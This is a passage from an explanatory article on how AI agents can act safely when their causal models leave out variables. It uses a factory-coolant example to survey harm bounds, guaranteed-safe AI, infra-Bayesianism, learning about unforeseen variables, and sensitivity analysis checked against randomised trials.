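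The bound can also cover tampering with the record of harm. One theory may define harm as what really happens, and another as what the record shows. While the recording system works, both theories fit the data equally well, so a small enough α keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the agent can avoid ever tampering. But it still can't include damage from coolant mist in its estimate unless it has a theory in which the mist causes that damage.

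Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that nothing limits overcaution, and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, which might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

### Proofs of safety relative to a model

A bound on harm could be part of a larger system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. The design has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may produce a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

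The usual objection is that such a proof covers only what is in the model. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig made this point in reply to Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*. He wrote that since all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the proof guarantees. In the factory, a verifier could validly prove from the naive model that the new setting's expected failure rate is below 12%, even though 20% of runs would fail.

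Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 99% confidence over 1,000 runs, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. An agent that has never thought of wear cannot estimate ε, just as it couldn't estimate the probability of "something else".

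They also argue that an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be true of such systems, but the coolant agent does harm because its model is poor.

Their third reply is the most convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model they are at least explicit. An operator who read the naive model could see that it had no variable for wear.

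The model may also allow a range of behaviour instead of making one prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for people and other systems too complex to predict. For example, the assumption-free limits on the new setting allow a failure rate anywhere from 4% to 64%. A proof based on these limits would hold whatever the hidden variable is, but it could not show that the failure rate would stay below 12%.

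ARIA, a British government research agency, runs the largest programme of this kind, with a budget of £59 million. The original 2024 plan was to demonstrate AI in areas such as energy and supply chains, with a "gatekeeper" to verify its actions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

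In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, his successor, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing and checking proofs with AI, and will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

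ARIA says it made this change because of the pace of AI progress, but the new focus also suits the method. Software is already a formal object, so a modeller could miss far fewer variables than in a factory or power grid. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The security of verified software still depends on the hardware and on what attackers can do, and in its *Safeguarded AI* funding call ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

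### Infra-Bayesianism

Heitzig also suggested that guarantees should use worst-case reasoning wherever probabilities are unsuitable. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, does this. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may specify only some features of the world and allow every probability distribution consistent with them. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result under those distributions, though it can still average over several hypotheses when it has reason to assign them probabilities. The true world can therefore be far more complicated than any hypothesis, provided one of the partial descriptions is correct.

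In the factory, a hypothesis might consist only of the assumption-free limits for each setting. The agent would then choose the old setting, whose worst case of 52% failures is better than the new one's 64%. This is the right choice, but it depends on how wide the hypothesis's ranges are. With the narrower ranges for Λ = 6, the agent would choose the new setting.

When an observation rules out some possibilities, a Bayesian agent discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent carries forward the reward it expected from them as a fixed amount. Without this step, worst-case planning can lead an agent to abandon a plan halfway through for no good reason.

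Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. In one test, it repeatedly chose between two actions, which earned a reward with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In risky worlds, the action with the 0.7 probability also had a small chance of incurring a penalty of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that they were in a risky world, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

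| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In safe worlds its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's, because it kept choosing the action with the lower reward. Aryal and colleagues told every agent that traps might exist, so the experiment tests how an agent handles a known danger when it has the wrong probability for it. An agent whose model left out traps would have had no worst case to avoid.

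Theorists have made progress on learning. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied a repeated game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows. The agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. Its regret after T rounds is:

regret = T × (best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis) − (total expected reward)

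*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents a version of this game that an agent can learn efficiently, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The agent's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds roughly halves its average shortfall. The agent doesn't need to learn every equation, since it can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses. The paper also proves that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

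Infra-Bayesianism still requires the list of hypotheses to contain a true one, so it weakens the assumption about the model class without removing it. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it supports a weaker guarantee. If the factory assumes only the widest ranges, the agent's long-run target is a failure rate of 52%, while the operators already achieve 16%.

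## Can an agent find out that a variable is missing?

An agent that notices a gap in its model can stop, run a trial or ask someone what it has overlooked. Some of the methods above depend on this. An adaptive plan needs a warning in time, whereas the pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented actions because the first warning could be a disaster. The coolant log contains no warning, since the naive model fits it exactly. The agent can learn about wear only from what happens after it acts, or from someone who already knows about it.

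### False beliefs that nothing contradicts

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that assigns probabilities to several causal models, acts on them and observes the results. The agent values an action for its immediate utility and for what it might reveal, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Sometimes the agent sees a result that all the models it believes in rule out. Bayes' rule then gives no answer, because it would require dividing by zero. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø therefore give the agent fallback beliefs, which it doesn't anticipate using, to determine what it will believe after each such surprise.

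A steady state occurs when the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces only results that leave those beliefs unchanged. The agent then repeats the action forever, even if the beliefs are false. In one example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members think the sun will not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. The sun rises every day, as they predicted. Skipping the ritual once would refute their belief, but they are too sure of it to see any reason to try.

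The other main example is a story about colonial India, where a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the snake population to fall from 1 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 2. His model leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the bounty. Some of these snakes escape, and the population rises to 2. Each point on this scale lowers utility by 2, and the bounty lowers it by 1, so he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His model can't explain the increase in snakes, so he abandons it and withdraws the bounty.

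The governor and the tribe are equally certain of a false model. The governor learns of his mistake because the action he chooses based on his model exposes it. But he moves straight to the true model only because Halpern, Piermont and Vierø put that model in his fallback beliefs. Their theory doesn't explain how he would think of breeding.

They prove that the agent always reaches a steady state if chance plays no part and the true model is among those it could ever come to consider. This is because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. In the steady state, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate utility under its beliefs, so it no longer gives up immediate utility to experiment.

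Neither result holds when outcomes are partly random. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each choice succeeds half the time. The agent considers only two models. In the first, right succeeds 75% of the time and left 50%. In the second, left succeeds 75% of the time and right 50%. If the agent keeps going right, it succeeds half the time, which fits the second model, so it switches to left. Left also succeeds half the time, which fits the first model, so the agent eventually switches back and continues alternating forever.

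The agent is stuck because Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other. It could avoid this by also checking each model's predictions against its actual results. If it had won 50 times out of 100 on each side, each model would have predicted 75 wins on one side, which is 25 too many, or nearly six standard deviations.

### What the coolant agent would notice

An agent that only forecasts could believe the naive model indefinitely, since its predictions stay correct while the operators choose the settings.

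If the agent applies the new setting to every machine, it expects 10 failures in 100 runs, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. It sees about 20, which is more than three standard deviations above what it expected. If the naive model were right, 20 or more failures would occur in about 1 trial in 500. The trial leads to about five more failures than the old setting would have caused, and about four more than the operators would have had.

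To benefit from this, the agent needs a rule for rejecting a model when the results are improbable. Twenty failures are possible under the naive model, so an agent that was certain of the model and updated only by Bayes' rule would keep it. A fixed limit on failures, like the one in the factory's adaptive plan, avoids this problem. That limit had about a 1% chance of a false alarm, so an agent that ran 100 such checks on accurate models could expect about one false alarm.

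Applying the old setting to every machine would also reveal the gap, but more slowly. The naive model predicts 20 failures in 100 runs, but about 15 would occur. This difference would take about 580 runs to reach three standard deviations, compared with about 80 runs on the new setting, which is the harmful action.

After an alarm, the agent can learn something useful without identifying the missing variable. The new setting fails in 20% of all runs, but the log shows that it failed in only 10% of the runs for which the operators chose it, which were 40% of the total. If the mix of machines has not changed, its failure rate on the other 60% would be:

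(0.20 − 0.4 × 0.10) / 0.6 = 26.7%

Those runs failed only 20% of the time on the old setting, so the operators were right to keep them off the new setting, whatever their reason. If the agent lets the operators choose again, the failure rate returns to 16%. The agent would need another trial to find out that the old setting would give a rate of 15%.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø also describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It estimates the probability s that an action will lead to something unforeseeable, and the value v of such a surprise:

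value of an action = s × v + (1 − s) × (value under the models it believes)

Suppose the coolant agent uses s = 20% for the new setting and 5% for the old, counts successful runs per 100, and ignores later rounds. The new setting is worth 0.2v + 72 and the old one 0.05v + 76, so the agent prefers the new setting if v is above about 27 and keeps the old one if it expects surprises to be worse than that. The agent must get s and v from elsewhere, just as a Bayesian needs outside estimates of the probability and harm of "something else".

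### Harm that is rare, delayed or irreversible

The trial works because ordinary failures are common, appear immediately and do limited damage. Suppose the new setting also wrecks a machine in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The agent would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a wreck, and it would have to wreck a machine to discover the danger. If a wreck is as bad as 200 ordinary failures, this risk adds the equivalent of 20 failures per 100 runs, twice the new setting's apparent benefit.

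A trial of any size can miss delayed harm if it ends too soon. If coolant mist takes two years to corrode the machine next door, a month-long trial will look normal. By the time the damage appears, every machine may have been on the new setting for most of those two years. The factory will probably have made other changes by then, which will make the cause harder to identify.

An agent may recognise its mistake only after it has caused irreversible harm. The cobra example leaves this problem out because each round of the formal model starts afresh, so the number of snakes returns to its old level as soon as the governor withdraws the bounty. In a real city, the escaped snakes would keep breeding.

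### When a search can succeed

After an alarm shows that its model is wrong, an agent may still have to search for the cause. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works out when an agent can find actions it doesn't know about, as when a video-game player looks for moves that nobody has explained. The paper starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and earns rewards by choosing actions. It adds an "explore" action, which has some chance of revealing a new action each time the agent uses it.

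Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on the sum of its chances of discovering a new action over all future attempts. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, the agent may search forever without finding a valuable action, so no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results. If the sum is infinite, the agent can eventually find every action, and Halpern, Rong and Saxena's URMAX algorithm learns to act near-optimally.

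In their example of an impossible case, attempt number t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)² if all the earlier ones failed. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is:

(3/4) × (8/9) × ... × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This is always above one half. The agent will probably never find the better action, even if it knows that exactly one exists and how much it would earn. Compare this with a chance that falls more slowly and one that stays the same:

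| Attempts | Found, if the chance is 1/(t + 1)² | Found, if the chance is 1/(t + 1) | Found, if the chance is always 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 45% | 91% | 40% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% | 99.4% |

An agent that doesn't know how many actions remain undiscovered must also decide when to stop exploring. URMAX explores until its chances of discovery on each attempt add up to a set total, then treats its list of actions as complete. With one state, a constant 5% chance of discovery and a 5% limit on the algorithm's overall probability of error, it explores 88 times. This calculation assumes that the agent knows its chances of discovery, but an agent that has never thought of wear has no obvious way to estimate its chance of thinking of it next week.

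The theorem covers unknown actions, not hidden variables. Halpern, Rong and Saxena say that unknown states cause no major problems, because an agent that reaches a new state can add it to its list. A hidden variable such as wear is harder to discover, because the agent can run a worn machine many times without seeing anything new. But the theorem's arithmetic would also apply to engineers looking for a hidden variable. If they try the most likely candidates first and their chance of success falls quickly with each attempt, they may never find it.

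### Learning about missing variables from an expert

Asking someone who knows can be much faster than searching. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns this way. In the paper's main example, a farming agent chooses seeds and fertiliser for barley. One year the crop is deformed, and a neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent has to add fungus to its causal graph and fungicide to its list of actions, then work out how both affect the harvest.

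The agent learns from its own results and from an expert, who answers its questions and volunteers advice when it performs badly. Innes and colleagues assume that the expert knows the whole problem and always gives honest, relevant advice. Once the agent has heard of a variable, it can observe the variable's value, but it can't recover past values.

They tested the agent on 10 randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables, 7 of which were actions. The agent started with one action and one outcome. On each problem, they ran 100 simulations of 3,000 pieces of evidence. They measured policy error, the average reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, where rewards ranged from 0 to 50. These are the results for the problems on which the learning agent did best and worst:

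| Agent | Policy error, best problem | Policy error, worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adds new variables | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Never adds variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but keeps less of what it had learned | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Learning new variables removed roughly 70% to 80% of the error, though starting with the full list was better still. Keeping the relative probabilities of the old causal structures when adding a variable also helped, much as Reverse Bayesianism requires. But even on the problem where adding variables helped most, the agent's total reward over the whole learning period was only 0.7% higher than that of an agent that never added any. Advice also reduced reward, because each message took the place of a chance to act. An expert who was quick to correct mistakes sent up to 15 times as many messages, and the agent's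 total reward on that problem fell by 30%.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the method to sequences of decisions. The agent can detect a missing variable when the expert recommends different actions at different times in situations that look identical to the agent. It concludes that the situations differ in some way it can't see, and asks the expert what the difference is. It also asks for a missing variable when it receives different rewards in situations that look the same. This second test assumes that rewards have no random element.

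They prove that in the long run the agent's error falls to a level the expert will tolerate. In a test with 14 variables and 14 actions, the agent had to shape, paint and connect two parts. It started out knowing only four actions and one variable (whether the parts were connected), and it learned to act optimally. In a smaller test, a robot fetched coffee for its owner. When the expert was tolerant, the robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because staying dry added little to its reward.

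The proof requires every variable to change the best action in at least one situation. Wear doesn't meet this condition, because the old setting is better for both worn and unworn machines. A supervisor who knew about wear would always correct the coolant agent by recommending the old setting, so her advice would never conflict. The agent would learn the right action but might never discover wear, so it could make the same mistake with the next new coolant.

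Both systems rely on an expert who already knows what is missing. Operators who can hear when a machine is worn could be that expert for wear, but they may not know about slow corrosion from the mist. Innes and Lascarides leave fallible experts to future work.

### Can an agent invent the missing variable?

Without an expert, an agent might try to learn its own variables from the data. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested planners that use such variables. Each planner simulated the effects of each of six possible actions for three steps. It rejected any action that it predicted would break a safety limit, and took no action if it rejected all six.

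One group of planners used a causal model with a separate mechanism for each variable, and others used less structured neural networks. Madapathi tested them on seven artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The scores below show violations of the safety limit on a scale where 0 matches a planner that simulates the true system and 1 matches a planner that predicts its actions will have no effect:

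| Planner's model | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Causal, using learned variables | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Causal structure helped when the model used the right variables, though the difference on the 10-variable systems was within the noise. It helped more when an action changed two variables at once, which never happened in training. In that case, the causal model scored 0.18 on the 10-variable systems and the best unstructured model scored 0.28 (lower is better).

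With learned variables, the causal model did worse than every unstructured model. When the planner set the third observed variable, for example, the causal model changed its third learned variable, but nothing in training ensured that the two corresponded. Correcting how the model handled actions, without retraining it, reduced its score on the 10-variable systems from 0.68 to 0.34.

Madapathi's test was small, used synthetic data, and did not remove any variables from the systems. The planners observed everything, with some noise, and their training data came from random interventions, so there was no hidden confounding to discover. The test does show that a learned variable can fit past data well and still mislead a planner. A coolant agent that invented a hidden variable to explain its 20 failures would face a similar risk. An agent can also use variables with a clear meaning to ask an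 expert a question, which Innes and Lascarides give as another reason to prefer them.

The test, released in October 2026, replaces an earlier version that reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the original causal model had learned a graph with no arrows.

### Diversity and selection instead of prediction

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, doubt that better modelling is the best way to prepare for the unforeseen. In most machine learning, researchers collect the problems they can anticipate, train one system on them and deploy it in a changing world. Lehman and colleagues call this "anticipate-and-train". They contrast it with "diversify-and-filter", in which many different approaches are tried in the world and only those that work survive. Evolution, science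 and competitive markets largely work this way.

Evolution has no model of the future, yet some organisms it produces cope with conditions their ancestors never met. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, spread rapidly through North America's Great Lakes after ships carried them there in the 1980s. Lehman and colleagues attribute this robustness to several features of evolution. It keeps producing new kinds of organism, and each new kind creates unfamiliar conditions for the others. The ways organisms learn can also change, and over long periods only lineages that withstand surprises persist.

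They also argue that preparing for known risks can make an agent more vulnerable to unknown ones. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel for its route is slightly more efficient on a normal day, but spare fuel helps in many emergencies that nobody has predicted. Recognising that a situation is new is not enough, because the agent also has to know how to respond. The sensible response to an unfamiliar mushroom is not to eat it, even if it resembles edible ones.

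A factory with 100 machines could apply this idea by trying the new coolant on 10 machines chosen at random. Collecting 100 runs would take ten times as long as it would with all the machines, and would still cause about five extra failures. But if the coolant ruined every machine that used it for a year, the factory would lose 10 machines instead of 100. This protection works even if nobody has thought of the cause, and it covers some of the delayed and irreversible harm that a short trial on every machine would miss.

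Selection removes only what fails by the standard in use. A factory that kept whichever setting had the fewest failures could keep one that harmed its operators. Selection also needs survivors, so it can't help if the first mistake destroys the factory. Zebra mussels are also a favourable example, because species that failed to establish in new places attract less attention.

The case for diversify-and-filter in machine learning still rests mainly on analogy. Lehman and colleagues present no experiment comparing the two strategies, and they know of no work that has directly tackled unforeseeable situations through open-ended search, the kind of machine learning closest to evolution. They acknowledge that the failures of current AI models keep changing, and that training on very broad data has produced systems that handle many unfamiliar situations well. For AI safety, they recommend training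 systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and adapt to them, rather than trying to anticipate every change.

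## How large an allowance does experience support?

An agent that can't find the missing variable still has to decide how much it might matter. Every method except the assumption-free bounds needs a number for this. The number may be Λ (the limit on how far a hidden variable can shift the odds of an action), an E-value threshold, or the probability of "something else". The agent can't calculate the number from its log, but it may be able to estimate it from the strength of the variables it has measured, or from how wrong similar estimates were when compared with randomised trials.

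### Benchmarking against measured variables

In benchmarking, researchers use a strong measured variable as a guide to how strong an unmeasured one could be. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a version for linear regression. They describe a hidden variable by two shares, both calculated after accounting for the measured variables:

- a is the share of the remaining variation in the action that it explains
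- b is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains among cases with the same action

Leaving the variable out then biases the estimated effect by:

bias = √(b × a / (1 − a)) × (spread of the outcome / spread of the action)

The spreads are the standard deviations that remain after the regression. In the coolant log their ratio is 0.74. Wear explains 25% of the variation in settings and 9.7% of the variation in failures, so the bias is 13.3 percentage points. That turns the new setting's apparent advantage of 10 points into a disadvantage of 3.3. (The true disadvantage is 5 points, but the regression gives worn machines less weight than their share of the runs.)

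Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to their software, recommend reporting a robustness value. This is the share that a and b must both reach, if they are equal, to remove the whole estimated effect:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f² is the share of the outcome's variation that the action explains, divided by the share it leaves unexplained. For the coolant log, f² is 0.018 and the robustness value is 12.6%. Like an E-value, the robustness value is only a threshold, so the agent needs something to compare it with.

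Suppose the log had a third column, showing which of two tool brands each run used. Brand explains 2% of the variation in settings and 3% of the variation in failures, and adjusting for it reduces the new setting's advantage from 10 points to 8.2. Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas for a hidden variable unrelated to brand are:

- a = kD × 0.02 / (1 − 0.02)
- b ≤ η² × 0.03 / (1 − 0.03)

The analyst chooses kD and kY, assuming that the hidden variable explains kD times as much variation in the action as brand does, and kY times as much in the outcome. The number η depends on kD, kY and the 2%, and is close to the square root of kY when the variables are weak. A hidden variable as strong as brand could remove another 1.9 points of the advantage, and one three times as strong could remove 5.9. The hidden variable would have to be more than four times as strong as brand to remove all 8.2 points.

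Wear explains about 12 times as much of the variation in settings as brand does, and three times as much of the variation in failures. If each brand accounted for half the runs, brand would have a Λ of about 1.35, compared with 6 for wear. An engineer who thought brand was one of the main influences on failures might therefore take too much reassurance from the result above.

Some analysts skip the formulas and assume that a and b equal the measured variable's own shares. *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, a guide on the software archive CRAN, shows that this shortcut can make a finding look robust when it isn't, even if the hidden variable is as strong as the measured one. One reason is that a is a share of the variation the measured variable leaves unexplained. If a measured variable explains 40% of the variation in the action, an equally strong and unrelated hidden variable explains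 40/60, or 67%, of the rest.

### Measured variables are not a random sample

The variables people record are not a random selection. Doctors record a patient's age and blood pressure because they already know these matter, so the variables they leave out may be weaker. If so, the strongest measured variable gives a generous allowance. But people also record what is easy to record, and those who made the past decisions may have relied on something else. The factory could copy the brand from an invoice, but the operators judged wear by ear. They acted on that judgment, which made wear a strong confounder, but they had no reason to write it down, so it was missing from the log.

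No theorem connects observed and hidden variables. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, point out that the true strength of confounding can differ by any amount from a benchmarked value, even with unlimited data. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) recommends benchmarking mainly to researchers with strong prior knowledge of which variables matter, and warns that benchmarking cannot rule out confounding.

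Recent work makes the comparison more demanding without removing this problem. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) suggests leaving out several measured variables at once and finding how many the analyst can omit, on average, before the confounding exceeds the robustness value. An analyst could then report, for example, that the finding would survive a group of hidden variables as strong as a typical group of five measured ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes how the travel company Booking.com uses robustness values and benchmarks, and recommends benchmarks for analysts who can judge a hidden variable's relative importance but not its absolute strength. An agent that has never conceived of the variable can't judge its relative importance either.

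### Database studies and drug trials

A comparison with randomised trials tests the estimates themselves. In medicine, the RCT-DUPLICATE project planned a series of such comparisons in advance. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports its results for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the researchers searched American insurance records for similar patients who had started the same drugs or close substitutes. They matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered their plan before analysing the outcomes.

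The database estimate was within the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66% of cases. In 75%, the two results matched on statistical significance, counting partial agreement. One pair had significant results in opposite directions. In a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the rate of the main outcome was 15% lower with the treatment, but in the database it was 13% higher.

Wang and Schneeweiss list a ratio from both studies for 29 of the trials. Dividing the larger ratio by the smaller gives the size of each error:

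| Database estimate | Median error | Errors below a factor of 1.5 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before matching | 1.31 | 23 of 29 | 1.83 |
| After matching | 1.13 | 28 of 29 | 1.67 |

Some of this error is chance, and some arises because the two studies did not measure quite the same effect. In the lung disease trial, for example, patients had to stop their usual medicine when they joined, which few patients do in ordinary care. When the researchers could copy a trial's design closely, 88% of estimates fell within the trial's interval, compared with 50% for the rest. A reanalysis by Heyard and colleagues, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, traced much of the disagreement to three design differences: stopping earlier treatment, starting treatment in hospital, and effects that took time to appear. The errors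 may therefore overstate confounding. But the researchers chose trials that they could imitate well with insurance records, so errors in ordinary database studies may be larger.

A wider review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), supports this second concern. It collected 106 pairs of observational and trial results from 49 studies. The correlation between the paired results was 0.58, compared with 0.82 in RCT-DUPLICATE. The observational estimate was within 20% of the trial's in 59% of pairs, and the two differed by a factor of more than about 1.43 in 17%. The errors nearly cancelled across all pairs, but not within each type of outcome. The observational ratios averaged 24% below the trials' for blood clots in the veins and 20% above for respiratory outcomes.

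Even these figures may make observational studies look more accurate than they are. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, and the researchers analysed their data after the trial results were out, so disappointing comparisons may have gone unpublished. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those studies overestimated the treatments' benefits, and their mortality results differed from the trials' by an average factor of 1.31. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which combines 29 reviews of drug research, found statistically significant differences in opposite directions in 17.6% of comparisons.

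### Advertising experiments

Observational estimates do much worse in online advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 experiments in which Facebook randomly withheld an advertisement from some users. They ignored the control groups and tried to estimate the advertisement's effect by comparing users who saw it with users who happened not to. They had over 5,000 facts about each user and used two methods with flexible machine-learning models.

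The table shows lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of an action among the people who saw it. The estimates come from the better of the two methods.

| Action | Median lift in the experiments | Median estimated lift | Median error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 115 |
| Adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 103 |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 57 |

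The estimates differed from the experimental results by a statistically significant amount in about three quarters of cases. The better adjustment method improved on a simple comparison of the two groups about 80% of the time, but the remaining error was often several times the true effect. For purchases, an overestimate of 57 percentage points would turn a true ratio of 1.05 into 1.62, an error of a factor of about 1.5, compared with a median factor of 1.13 in RCT-DUPLICATE.

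Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure more to the data than to the methods. Facebook chooses which advertisement to show through an auction, using predictions about the user at that moment, and does not keep most of this information. Thousands of recorded variables did not make up for the few missing ones that determined the choice. The coolant log has the same defect, because the operators chose settings using information that nobody recorded.

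### Using a trial to set a lower limit on confounding

If the agent has both a log and a trial, it can work out how much hidden confounding the log must contain. De Bartolomeis and colleagues do this by running a sensitivity analysis in reverse:

1. Choose a value of Λ, starting at 1.
2. Calculate the range of effects that the observational data allow at that value.
3. Check whether the trial's result is inside the range, allowing for sampling error in both studies.
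4. If it is outside, raise Λ and repeat.

The first value that passes is a lower limit on the true Λ, and this limit holds with a chosen level of confidence when the samples are large. In the coolant example, a very large trial would show the true failure rates, which the ranges first include at Λ = 2.67. The agent learns that Λ is at least 2.67, though its true value is 6. With 100 trial runs on each setting, sampling error would reduce the limit to about 1.4.

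De Bartolomeis and colleagues show that, with enough data, the limit reaches the true value if the hidden variable completely determines the outcome. If the hidden variable is unrelated to the outcome, the limit stays at 1, no matter how strongly that variable influenced the choice of action.

They applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative, whose observational study and trial gave conflicting results on hormone therapy. A Λ of 1.16 would have been enough to cast doubt on the therapy's apparent benefit for coronary heart disease, and the trial showed that Λ was at least 1.22. The main missing variable was how long each woman had already been taking hormones. Among women who had never taken them before, the lower limit on Λ fell to 1.01, below the 1.02 needed to cast doubt on the result. For stroke it fell only to 1.05, still high enough to cast doubt on that result, which fits experts'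 suspicion that other confounders remain.

These limits are valid only if the effect is the same in the trial and in ordinary care for people with the same recorded characteristics. If it isn't, the method counts the difference as confounding. It also misses confounding that cancels out on average, and it can't put a limit on confounding among people unlike those in the trial. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) addresses the related problem of applying a trial's result to a new population. Even a perfect trial needs a separate allowance for unrecorded variables that change the size of the effect and differ between the trial participants and the new population.

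A factory that has run the trial no longer needs the lower limit on Λ to choose between these two coolants. The limit is useful for later decisions, such as whether to use a third coolant that appears only in the log. If the operators chose that coolant in the same way, a Λ below 2.67 would be hard to defend. But the agent still has no upper limit on Λ, and it needs one to guarantee that an action is safe.

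### A default for a familiar field

The trial comparisons suggest a default allowance of about 1.5 for drug studies that resemble RCT-DUPLICATE's. Wang and Schneeweiss calculate that about 95% of database studies should differ from their matching trials by no more than that factor. An error of this size requires a Λ of at least 1.5, and the E-value for a ratio of 1.5 is 2.4. A cautious agent could therefore decline to act on a benefit with an E-value below 2.4 unless it had other evidence. This would exclude many published findings, since the median E-values in the review by Blum and colleagues were between 1.8 and 2.0. The allowance should be larger for less carefully matched studies.

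The same reasoning gives a different answer for advertising. Errors by a factor of 1.5 are typical there, and the true effect on purchases is usually a few per cent. An allowance large enough to cover most errors would rule out almost every campaign, including the effective ones. Gordon and colleagues conclude that experiments remain necessary.

In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised 2026), the same researchers later trained a model on 2,226 experiments to predict the effect of campaigns that had no control group. Its predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in effect per dollar between campaigns, compared with 19% for the industry's usual measure, which counts purchases soon after a click. In 8–12% of cases, the predictions and the experiments led to different conclusions about whether a campaign had succeeded. The model learns the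 usual relation between misleading measurements and true effects, so the researchers don't need to list the missing variables.

### Why the default does not carry over

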